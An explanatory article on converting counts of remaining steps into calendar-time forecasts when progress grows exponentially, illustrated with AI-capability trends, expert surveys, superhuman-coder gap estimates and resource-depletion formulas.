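# Forecasting Calendar Time from Remaining Steps When Progress Is Exponential

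## Steps, rates and calendar time

Forecasting calendar time from remaining steps is a way to estimate when a technology will reach some future point. The forecaster estimates how much work remains and how fast people will do it, then combines the two into a date. Forecasters often use this method for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers can name things that current systems lack but have no finished example whose development they could time. The method applies equally to any technology whose remaining work someone can list or measure.

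At a constant pace, the time left is the number of remaining steps divided by the number finished each year. Twenty steps at two a year take ten years. In many technologies, though, something in the process grows exponentially, by a constant percentage every year, and this division can then be wrong by a large factor.

A *milestone* is the event whose date is being forecast, defined precisely enough to tell whether it has happened. A *step* is one unit of the remaining distance, which may be a missing idea, an item on a list of gaps, a percentage point of progress toward the milestone, or a doubling of some measure. The *rate* is the number of steps a field takes in a year. A *doubling time* is how long a growing quantity takes to double, and it means little unless one specifies the quantity.

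Sources quote the same growth rate in different forms, which can make one trend look like several. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research organisation updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The dashboard also gives this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

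Dividing the remaining steps by the current rate gives the *distance at today's rate*, which is the number of years those steps would take if the rate stayed constant. *Linear extrapolation* is the closely related assumption that future steps will take as long as past ones did on average. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, states this assumption when it extrapolates from surveys of researchers, a method Robin Hanson suggested. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends heavily on how one defines a step.

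### Ten percent of the way to $10 billion

In 2021, Mark Xu illustrated this with a savings account, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman. A $1 deposit growing at 10% a year reaches $10 billion after about 241 years. Measured in dollars, the saver is ten percent of the way there at $1 billion, after about 217 years. A saver who assumed that the whole would take ten times as long as the first tenth would expect to wait 2,174 years. The other $9 billion arrives within the next 24 years, so that estimate is too long by a factor of nine.

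The error comes from the unit, not the multiplication. At 10% a year, an account that starts at $1 takes 217 years to gain the first billion dollars and about 13 months to gain the last billion on the way to $10 billion, so a billion dollars is a poor step. A doubling is a good step because each one takes the same time, roughly 7.3 years. Growing from $1 to $10 billion takes about 33 doublings. A tenth of that is a little over three doublings, which brings the account to $10 after 24 years. Multiplying the unrounded figure by ten gives the correct answer, 241 years.

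| Balance | Years elapsed | Share of the way, in dollars | Share of the way, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 24 | 0.0000001% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 121 | 0.001% | 50% |
| $1 billion | 217 | 10% | 90% |
| $10 billion | 241 | 100% | 100% |

Halfway through the saving period, the account holds a hundred-thousandth of the target, so anyone looking only at dollars would conclude that the saver had barely started.

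The saver's forecast is easier than a forecast of AI progress. The saver knows the interest rate and the current balance, and the account keeps compounding for more than two centuries. Someone forecasting AI has to estimate the growth rate from a few years of data and can't assume that the growth will last. The example also doesn't justify shortening every long forecast. An expert who says a field is "ten percent of the way" may be counting something like dollars or something like doublings, and if it's doublings, multiplying the time elapsed so far by ten is correct. The forecaster has to ask the expert which one is meant.

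### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that progress is exponential may mean that a capability doubles at regular intervals, that inputs such as money and computation do, or that the number of steps a field takes each year does. These claims lead to different dates:

- If a capability doubles regularly, the wait is the number of doublings left times the doubling time.
- If inputs double, no date follows yet, because each new step may demand more input than the one before.
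- If the number of steps per year doubles, the milestone arrives sooner than the distance at today's rate suggests, and the gap widens as the distance grows.

Suppose a project has 30 steps left and currently completes one step a year. If each step is a doubling of some capability and the doubling time stays constant, the remaining steps will take 30 years. They will also take 30 years if inputs double every year and each step needs twice the input of the last, provided someone keeps paying for the inputs. But if the number of steps completed per year doubles every decade, the project will finish in about 16 years. All three cases can be called "exponential", so the word alone doesn't establish whether the wait is 30 years or 16.

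### A capability that doubles

One example from AI is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI-testing organisation METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly by timing them. It then fits a curve relating a system's chance of success to the human time. The system's horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which proposed the measure, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

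At seven months per doubling, going from a horizon of one hour to one of 128 hours takes seven doublings, or 49 months. The horizon reaches 64 hours, half the target, with only seven months left. When progress is exponential, the field completes the same number of doublings every year. A forecaster who counts the remaining doublings and then shortens the estimate because progress is exponential has therefore counted the same growth twice.

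Whether a capability "doubles" depends partly on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one score, and Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. Over much the same period, the time horizon, measured in hours of task length, has curved upwards. These trends are compatible because taking a logarithm turns equal multiplications into equal distances. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses the logarithm of the time horizon for this reason, to put progress on a roughly linear scale.

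Neither scale measures AI capability itself, so neither picture shows the real shape of AI progress. METR warns that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. For dating a milestone, the choice of scale matters less than using the same scale for the remaining distance and the speed. The saver mistakenly mixed scales, measuring the distance in dollars although the account grew at a steady pace only in doublings.

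### Inputs that double

Figures for inputs are often the most dramatic, but they are the least directly connected to a date. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to tenfold yearly growth in *effective compute*, a single measure that combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. They decline to turn this into a growth rate for AI capabilities. They write that continued exponential growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, "or anything in-between".

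Epoch's two trends show one version of this gap, with training computation growing fivefold each year while the capabilities index rises by 14 points. If both trends hold, exponential growth in training computation accompanies linear growth in the index, at about six points per doubling, and better algorithms account for some of those points. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, assumes a different kind of diminishing returns, in which quadrupling the computation used for research only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability.

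Budgets also limit how fast inputs can grow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a model of time horizons with OpenAI's past spending on computation and the company's projections to 2030. Allowing for slower growth in that spending moves the forecast from 2029 to 2033 for when AI will succeed at month-long tasks half the time. The paper presents the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the exact years deserve little weight. Still, the comparison shows how the doubling time for capability can depend on how fast spending grows, so extrapolating the capability trend can mislead if that growth slows.

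Counting steps in inputs rather than years can change a forecast even when the forecaster has no view on how far away the milestone is. A 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treated the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Counting each calendar year as an attempt gave a central estimate of 4% for the probability of AGI by 2036. Counting by researcher-years gave 8%, and counting by computation gave 15%. These two estimates were higher because the author expected the research workforce and its computation to grow quickly over the period, so the same years contained more attempts.

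### A pace that doubles

The strongest claim is that the rate of taking steps is itself growing, and its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) recalls a Nobel laureate on a panel who dismissed worries about self-replicating nanomachines, saying nobody would see them for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of progress at the rate at the time, but answered that the rate was doubling every decade, so that progress would take only 25 calendar years.

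The total changes slightly if the rate climbs smoothly. The first decade then delivers about 14 years' worth of progress at the starting rate, the second about 29 and the third about 58. That adds up to 101, so the century of progress takes about 30 years. Kurzweil also held that the acceleration was itself accelerating, which may account for the difference. Either way, most of the progress comes in the final decade, and a forecaster checking after ten years would find only a seventh of it complete.

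*How Much Progress?*, a sharp reply to Kurzweil's figures on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calculates that his claim of 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century implies 7% more progress each year than the year before. Extended backwards, that growth rate implies that the decade from 1992 to 2002 saw as much human progress as the million years before it, which the post presents as absurd. This does not fully refute Kurzweil, who thought the rate of progress had doubled more slowly in the past. The post also objects that it is unclear what "progress" measures, and this is harder to answer. A doubling time for the rate of progress requires a unit of progress, and two people would not count "paradigm shifts" alike.

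More recently, AI forecasters have tried to supply a unit for the remaining steps. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The next milestone is a system that can do the same with the best human researcher's job. They estimate the gap between the two in years of work by humans alone, with computing hardware held fixed, and give a 15% chance of no gap and otherwise a median of four years. They also estimate that AI assistance would speed up the work fivefold at the start of the gap, rising to 25-fold at the end. A simulation combining these estimates gives a median of 0.3 calendar years.

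This separation lets a critic accept the four years and dispute the speed-up, or the reverse, but the inputs are still uncertain. For the last stretch, up to AI that far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone would need 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. They later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and they published a newer model at the end of 2025.

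Growing inputs and a growing pace can also work together. *Agreements Have a Clock* models research that speeds up as computation grows and speeds up further as AI improves. In the model, capability reaches the halfway mark after about 15 months and covers the second half in about three. An observer at the halfway mark who extrapolated linearly would expect the second half to take another 15 months. These numbers are products of the model's assumptions, not observations, but they show how late the warning can come when the pace is rising.

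### The order of work

A forecaster therefore starts by defining the milestone and counting the steps that remain. This is difficult even for a milestone as simple as a 128-hour time horizon. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so without a better test nobody could tell whether the milestone had been reached. Next, the forecaster chooses a formula for converting steps of that type into years. This comes before any measuring because the type of step determines which rate to measure. The forecaster then measures that rate, adjusts it for changes ahead, such as tighter spending or help from AI in the research itself, and puts it into the formula. The answer should be a range of dates, since an error in the count or the rate carries through to the result. Before relying on that range, the forecaster should compare it with the record of earlier forecasts made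 in the same way.

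## Defining the milestone and counting what remains

A forecast of "ten years to AGI" conveys very little unless the forecaster defines AGI, because the definition can determine whether any distance remains. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he wishes everyone could agree that AI has already passed AGI. Demis Hassabis rejected that idea when asked about it in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), and said AGI was five to ten years away. He defines AGI as a system with every human cognitive capability, including the ability to devise a theory like general relativity or found a new genre of art. He also wants it to match people's physical skills.

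A narrower milestone is easier to define precisely. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines the superhuman coder with numbers. Using 5% of its computing budget, an AI company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include building experiments but not choosing which ones to run. An insider could check most of this from company records. Leaving out the choice of experiments also means fewer remaining steps to count, because nobody has to estimate how far AI is from good judgement about research.

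With the milestone fixed, the forecaster can choose a kind of step and count how many are left.

### Missing ideas

The most natural way to count the remaining steps is to list the unsolved problems. The count is useful only if the list is complete and someone knows how often researchers solve problems of that size.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs. His examples were continual learning (learning that continues after training ends), better memory, more efficient context windows (the material a model can consider at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. Fortune (2026) reported the same list from another of his talks at Davos, except that learning from a few examples replaced context windows. Later in the conversation with Kantrowitz, Hassabis also called a model of how the physical world works essential for AGI, though neither list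 includes one.

Hassabis also names more problems than breakthroughs. Presumably he expects one idea to solve several problems, or more computation and data to solve some of them. He says scaling up existing methods might be enough, but thinks it probably won't be. So his remarks support a count of four, two, one or possibly zero, depending on how one defines a step.

In January 2025 Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the pieces missing for AGI, which he put three to five years away. A year later planning and memory were still on his list, and his estimate had grown to five to ten years. The lists don't show whether the year's work brought either item closer, because "better memory" could mean any amount of improvement.

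Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, two former Epoch AI researchers who founded a company to automate work, were more explicit about the rate. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu counted about one major "unlock" every three years over the previous decade: game playing, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning together with coding and perhaps mathematics. He suggested that AI might still need coherence over very long periods, agency, and full multimodal understanding (handling images and sound as well as text) before it could match humans at remote work. Of these, only coherence over long periods clearly matches an item on Hassabis's two lists, long-term planning.

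At one unlock every three years, Besiroglu's three items would take nine years. But he also gave the rate as one unlock per thousandfold increase in training computation, so the three would need a billionfold increase. He thought the world might manage only another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold before AI took up a sizeable share of economic output, which is enough for about one unlock. Erdil expected AI that can do literally everything in remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu somewhat sooner. One unlock every three years would produce six or seven in twenty years, so Erdil presumably expected a slower pace, a longer list, or both. Hassabis didn't state a rate, but one or two breakthroughs in five to ten years means one every two and a half to ten years.

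A historical rate also depends on how finely a forecaster divides past progress into steps. Besiroglu treats Go, chess and the video game Dota as one unlock. Counting them separately would give a faster rate, but the forecaster would then have to divide the remaining progress just as finely.

Patel suspected that the remaining pieces were small. He pointed out that turning a language model into a chatbot had taken about 1% more computation, and that adding reasoning had apparently taken similarly little. Besiroglu answered that such steps look small only in hindsight, since a team trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would first have needed vastly more data, larger computing clusters and more efficient models. A count of remaining ideas can therefore be too low, because one item on the list can depend on a dozen others that nobody wrote down. Besiroglu's objection doesn't refute Patel,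 who replied that much of the groundwork now exists.

Some forecasters have tried to count insights systematically. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a forum post about one such attempt, quotes the model's main assumption that AI progresses by accumulating insights that improve capability without using more resources. The Median Group, a research group, compiled a list of major past insights to estimate the pace of discovery. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take. The list is evidence about the pace but not about the total number of insights needed, so the result depends heavily on the user's guess.

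A commenter on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias explained when a guess like "a third of the way" makes sense. If intelligence requires many insights of about equal importance and difficulty, the guess has a fairly clear meaning and supports an estimate of the work left. A forecaster has much less basis for an estimate if intelligence requires a few deep laws, because the next law may be nothing like the last.

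### Percentages of the way

Hanson, an economist, asked for the percentage directly instead of using a list. Between 2012 and 2017 he asked roughly 15 AI experts, in various social settings, how far their own subfield had come in the previous 20 years compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists answers ranging from under 0.5%, for producing explanations that humans can understand, to past human level, for constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of conditions). Most are between 5% and 10%.

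The extrapolation divides the 20 years by the fraction covered and subtracts the 20 years already spent. An expert who answered 5% in 2012 implied a total of 400 years, with 380 left at the time and 372 left in 2020. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) also reports a median wait of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 10% in 2012 would have left 172 years in 2020. When the fractions are this small, an expert's offhand choice between two round numbers can change the forecast by 200 years.

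Experts gave different answers even for the same subfield. In 2013 Claire Cardie said natural language processing had come 20% of the way, which implied 80 more years. In 2016 Henry Kautz said it had come 10% of the way, which implied 180 more years. Peter Norvig told Hanson that he agreed with Cardie, but the details he gave were hard to convert to a percentage. He said speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable, search engines had far surpassed human recall, and deeper question answering still had far to go.

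In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a more careful version of the question in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents considered where their area stood when they began working in it, where it stood in 2016, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied there. They then estimated what percentage of the distance from the first of these to the last the area had covered. AI Impacts discarded answers of 100% or more, which left 107 of 111. Someone who had worked in an area for five years and answered 10% implied a total of 50 years, with 45 left in 2016 and 41 left in 2020.

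The median wait from 2020 was 36 years, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. The answers varied enormously with experience:

| Time in the subfield | Responses | Median implied wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years |
| All respondents | 107 | 36 years |

Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field, so experience accounts for part of the difference between the surveys. AI Impacts suggests two reasons why veterans' answers imply longer waits. Most of the progress may have happened recently, in which case veterans' averages include slower years that newcomers did not see. Or newcomers may overestimate the significance of the progress they have seen.

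The answers about acceleration lend some support to the first explanation. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield had sped up, as did four of the nine people (44%) who answered Hanson on this point. If the acceleration continues, even the newcomers' 24 years would be too long, but if it was temporary, the veterans' long average might be the better guide. The survey answers aren't enough to determine which is true, and the 142-year figure comes from only eight people.

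The 36-year figure is hard to interpret for two more reasons. First, the calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but AI might need a subfield that is far slower than the median or doesn't exist yet. Second, answers from researchers who named a broad area such as "machine learning" implied a median of 32 years, compared with 44 for those who named a narrow one. This is odd because human-level machine learning as a whole would seem to require human-level performance in each of its parts.

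Both surveys predate today's language models, so neither 36 nor 372 years is a current forecast. More recent work replaces the expert's impression with tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It tests ten domains of ability, drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) concluded that AI was already halfway to AGI and that most of the remaining work was ordinary research and engineering. According to the Substack edition, Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

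The missing points may be harder to gain than the earlier ones. GPT-5 lacks 43 points, and 23 of them are in long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it scored no better than GPT-4. The 30 points gained between the two models all came from other domains, and GPT-5 already has full marks in two of those, mathematics and reading/writing. A forecaster who divides the missing points by the past pace is therefore assuming that progress will begin in domains where the two scores show none. Progress may well begin there, because a domain can stall simply because nobody has worked on it seriously, but the total score is not evidence that it will.

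*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the domain scores, since excellence in one domain can hide a complete absence of ability in another. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0% if judged by their weakest domain, memory storage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts it as a strength that this kind of definition takes its domains from a theory AI researchers can't revise to suit themselves, but points out that the researchers still choose how to weight the domains, adapt human tests to machines and combine the scores. A score of 57% is easier to check than an expert's hunch, but it doesn't directly measure how far AI is from the milestone.

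### Gaps with sizes

Lifland and Jurkovic start from a future AI system that scores about as well as the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR gave people up to eight hours. They list seven gaps between that system and the superhuman coder, and estimate how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of AI progress. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch estimated the same gaps. The table gives everyone's median estimates in months.

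| Gap | What closing it requires | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | A vague brief and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
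| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are rough guides because the estimates are wide and extend much further above the median than below it. Lifland's 80% interval for the time-horizon gap is 2 to 144 months, with a median of 18, and his interval for feedback loops is 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6. The median of the total is therefore probably higher than the sum of the medians. These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, so converting them to a date also requires an estimate of how that pace will change.

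FutureSearch's total is the largest even though its time-horizon gap is the smallest. It estimates 61.9 months for the other six gaps, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and 16.6 for Jurkovic. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch calls feedback loops the biggest disagreement. Developers train today's systems with human ratings or automatic checks, and long, vague projects provide few of either. If a task takes a person six months, he finds it hard to see how researchers could build an AI that does it in much less than six months of development, because they would need about that long to produce examples or verify the results.

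Lifland expects skill at long projects to carry over, because such projects already contain many stretches without clear feedback. But he admits that progress on easily checked tests has repeatedly surprised him while the effect on real work has been smaller than he expected, which supports FutureSearch's position.

The derivations suggest that these numbers are reasonable guesses by informed people, even where they are given to a decimal place. To size the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that losing the ability to make several attempts and keep the best would set progress back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by two to ten to reach tasks that are very hard to evaluate, then took 10% to 50% of the result because closing the earlier gaps would already have covered most of the distance. Jurkovic's rough calculation gave 12 to 24 months, and he expected closing the earlier gaps to cover about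 half of that, leaving 6 to 12. Yet his median was 3 months, partly because he thought training on easily checked tasks might generalise well.

On engineering complexity, Lifland assumed that the amount of code a system can handle doubles regularly, much as its time horizon does. FutureSearch thought that changes to very large codebases might be different in kind and might require new training data. On cost, Lifland relied on evidence that the price of a given level of AI performance falls around fiftyfold a year, while Schwarz expected closer to tenfold. In December 2025, Lifland added a correction for an error in his reasoning about cost and speed. He wrote that a better method would have given about 0.7 years from one set of data and 1.9 years from another, instead of his original 6.9 months.

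The seventh row is an allowance for gaps that nobody has identified. It makes up about 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Schwarz's leading candidate for such a gap is communication, because a team of agents has to decide which approach to try, who does which part and how to combine the results.

Critics doubt that any such allowance is large enough. They argue that people are poor at judging what a task requires, so new gaps appear once AI closes the ones on a list. For example, people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but chess programs play well without it. A defender can answer that most earlier tests were clearly far from the final goal, whereas a system that closed the first six gaps here would already be working quickly and cheaply on an AI company's real projects. This answer is somewhat persuasive for coding,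 where the list ends close to the job itself, but much less so for a milestone like Hassabis's AGI, where nobody can describe the last gap in comparable detail.

### Doublings to a threshold

If a measured capability doubles regularly, the forecaster needs only its current level and the level the milestone requires to count the doublings that remain. Tests give the current level, so the main judgement is where to set the required level. In one model, Lifland and Jurkovic start from 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, completed 80% of the time. Jurkovic's median estimate of the task length a superhuman coder must be able to handle is 1.5 months, while Lifland's is ten years.

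The two thresholds are about 250 and 20,000 hours of working time, counting 2,000 hours to the year. The number of doublings needed to reach a threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the starting level. Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours is 1,000 times the starting level of 15 minutes, so reaching it takes about ten doublings, which multiply a quantity by 1,024.

| Threshold | Working hours | Multiple of 15 minutes | Doublings |
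|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 250 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 6 months (Lifland, for real work) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 12.0 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median on METR's tasks) | 20,000 | 80,000 | 16.3 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's 80% interval) | 2.4 million | 9.6 million | 23.2 |

An 80-fold disagreement about the threshold therefore comes to 6.3 doublings, which would take about 28 months at 4.5 months each, the forecast's median for the pace in early 2025. A forecaster who set the threshold twice too high would add only one doubling, but one who took "ten years" to mean calendar hours, including nights and weekends, would add about two.

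The third row of the table explains most of the disagreement. Lifland thinks a horizon of six months would be enough if it were measured on real work tasks against the times of the best human engineers. He raises it to ten years for METR's tasks because they leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and because the people METR timed were often not experts and didn't know the code they were working on. When METR hired such people to fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular staff. Slower human times make an AI's horizon look longer than it would if experts had been timed.

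Jurkovic also starts from how people did on METR's tasks but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He says the people METR timed have a horizon of only around 90 minutes, so AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks well before its horizon reaches months. Lifland's argument seems stronger for this milestone, which requires AI to replace a company's best engineers on code they know well. Jurkovic's argument is a useful check on very high thresholds, since no human engineer would reach a ten-year horizon on these tests either.

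The threshold also includes the required reliability. Raising the required chance of success from 50% to 80% shortens a system's horizon about fivefold, which adds about 2.3 doublings to the remaining count. A forecaster who takes the current level from a 50% chart and the threshold from an 80% requirement will leave those doublings out.

Lifland's extra doublings between six months and ten years account for mostly the same difficulties as the sized gaps. He gives more weight to the model with explicit gaps because he would rather estimate each difficulty than leave them all implicit in one threshold. Either approach can work, but combining them carelessly double-counts difficulties, as when someone raises the threshold because of poor feedback and then adds a separate feedback gap.

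### Tests of a usable count

A count can serve as a distance only if its steps are comparable in size. One check is whether someone could split one item into two, or merge two into one, without changing the amount of work. "Continual learning" and "better memory" could easily be counted as one problem or five. Lifland and Jurkovic avoid this by expressing every gap in months, so splitting a six-month gap into two three-month gaps doesn't change the total. Their estimates may be wrong, but a critic can see and dispute each one.

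A forecaster also has to establish whether the steps come one after another. Lifland and Jurkovic define each milestone as everything in the previous one plus a further difficulty, which lets them add the gaps up. If different teams could close all seven gaps at the same time, the total would be only the longest gap, which is 18 months for Lifland, 16 for Jurkovic and 18.3 for FutureSearch. The disagreement between estimates of 32.6 and 74.6 months would nearly disappear. This comparison is rough, because the forecasters sized each gap assuming AI had already crossed the earlier ones. It still suggests that the order of the work, which lists of missing ideas rarely specify, can matter as much as the sizes of the gaps.

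Comparing independent lists of the missing pieces can help show whether a list is complete, which is hard to test directly. If two knowledgeable people each name three or four missing pieces and agree on only one, both have probably left something out. The allowance for unknown gaps should then be large, and certainly larger than if several people had separately arrived at the same list.

Finally, other people should be able to tell when a step is complete. They could in principle check "Change more than 20,000 lines in a codebase of more than 500,000, with 80% reliability", but not "better long-term planning". Someone still has to build the test for the precise version. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in 2025 that no benchmark could yet settle their gap predictions, because AI would already have saturated the relevant ones by the time it reached those gaps. Without new benchmarks, a forecaster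 who finds the milestone still distant after two years can't tell whether progress was slow or the original count was too low.

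## Converting remaining steps into years

After counting comparable steps, a forecaster still needs to know how the time per step is changing. The formula is different depending on whether progress doubles at regular intervals, the rate of progress grows, or each step takes more work than the last.

### Doublings of a capability

The simplest case is a capability that doubles at regular intervals. If N is the number of doublings left and D is the doubling time, the time left is

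T = N × D

In early 2025, Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder was about ten doublings away and Lifland's was 16.3. At 4.5 months per doubling, reaching them would take 3.7 and 6.1 years. At seven months, it would take 5.8 and 9.5 years. An error in the doubling time changes the whole forecast proportionally, unlike an error in the target.

### A growing rate of steps

Now suppose the steps are items on a list or percentage points, and the number a field completes each year doubles every D years. If the field completes R steps a year today, it will complete them at a rate of R × 2^(t/D) after t years. Adding up (integrating) this rate from now until year T gives the number of steps completed by then:

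R × (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The forecaster sets this total equal to the number of steps remaining and divides both sides by R. The remaining steps divided by R are the distance at today's rate, L. Solving for T gives

T = D × log₂(1 + L × ln 2 / D)

If the distance is 100 years at today's rate and the rate doubles every five years, L × ln 2 / D is 13.86, and adding one gives 14.86. The base-2 logarithm of that is 3.89, so the rate doubles 3.89 times before the milestone is reached, which takes 19.5 years. A distance of 200 years would take 24.2 years.

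| Distance at today's rate | Rate doubles every 5 years | Rate doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 20 years | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| 50 years | 14.9 | 21.6 |
| 100 years | 19.5 | 29.9 |
| 200 years | 24.2 | 38.9 |
| 400 years | 29.1 | 48.4 |

With a doubling time D of five years, doubling the distance L from 100 to 200 years adds 4.8 years to the forecast, because the field is moving almost 15 times as fast by the time it has covered the first 100. For long distances, each doubling of L adds roughly one doubling time. The forecast is therefore less sensitive to an error in the count of remaining steps than to a proportional error in D. At a distance of 100 years, doubling D from five years to ten adds 10.4 years.

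If L is less than half of D, accounting for growth shortens the estimated wait by less than 15%, so dividing the remaining steps by the current rate is good enough for most purposes.

People who study natural resources use the same equation to estimate how long a deposit will last when consumption keeps growing. Physicist Albert Bartlett's *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* starts with consumption that grows by a fixed percentage each year. Its doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage. In a description of Bartlett's collected papers, the American Physical Society gives his "exponential expiration time" as (1/k) × ln(kR/r₀ + 1), where k is the growth rate, R is the size of the deposit and r₀ is current consumption. Replacing k with ln 2 / D and R/r₀ with L gives the formula above.

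A chromium reserve that would last 420 years at constant consumption lasts roughly 95 if consumption grows by 2.6% a year, and a reserve five times the size lasts roughly 155. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, which extrapolated resource use in this way, describes the method as best suited to the very near future and to quantities that other trends don't much influence. A forecast of AI research over several decades meets neither condition, because the pace of research depends on chips, money and researchers.

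### Steps that keep getting costlier

A field can put in more effort every year without speeding up. Suppose its effort, in researchers, money or computation, doubles every E years, while each step costs r times as much as the last. The time per step settles at E × log₂ r, which is how long effort takes to grow by a factor of r. The time left for N steps is then

T = N × E × log₂ r

If effort doubles every two years and each step takes four times as much work as the last, effort has to double twice per step, so each step takes four years. A field that starts at one unit of effort per year does about 8.7 units of work in the first four years, 34.6 in the next four and 138.5 in the four after that. Each total is four times the one before, which is enough for exactly one more step. Ten steps take 40 years, and because they are evenly spaced, their dates alone would not reveal that effort was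 growing exponentially.

The effect of growth is easiest to see when growth stops. If effort levels off at four units a year after the first four years, the next step takes 8.7 years and the one after it takes 35.

Besiroglu's count of missing "unlocks" fits this pattern because he thought each one needed about a thousand times more training computation than the last. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years. His three remaining unlocks would take 13 years at that pace, compared with nine years at his historical rate of one every three years.

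Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, offer the best-known evidence that successive steps take more effort. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so they calculate productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers. They found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

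Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes their interpretation, summarises the data. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year, doubling roughly every two years, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research effort therefore doubled about every ten years, and each doubling of density took about 14% more research than the one before. Crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while the research behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Research effort across the American economy has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed.

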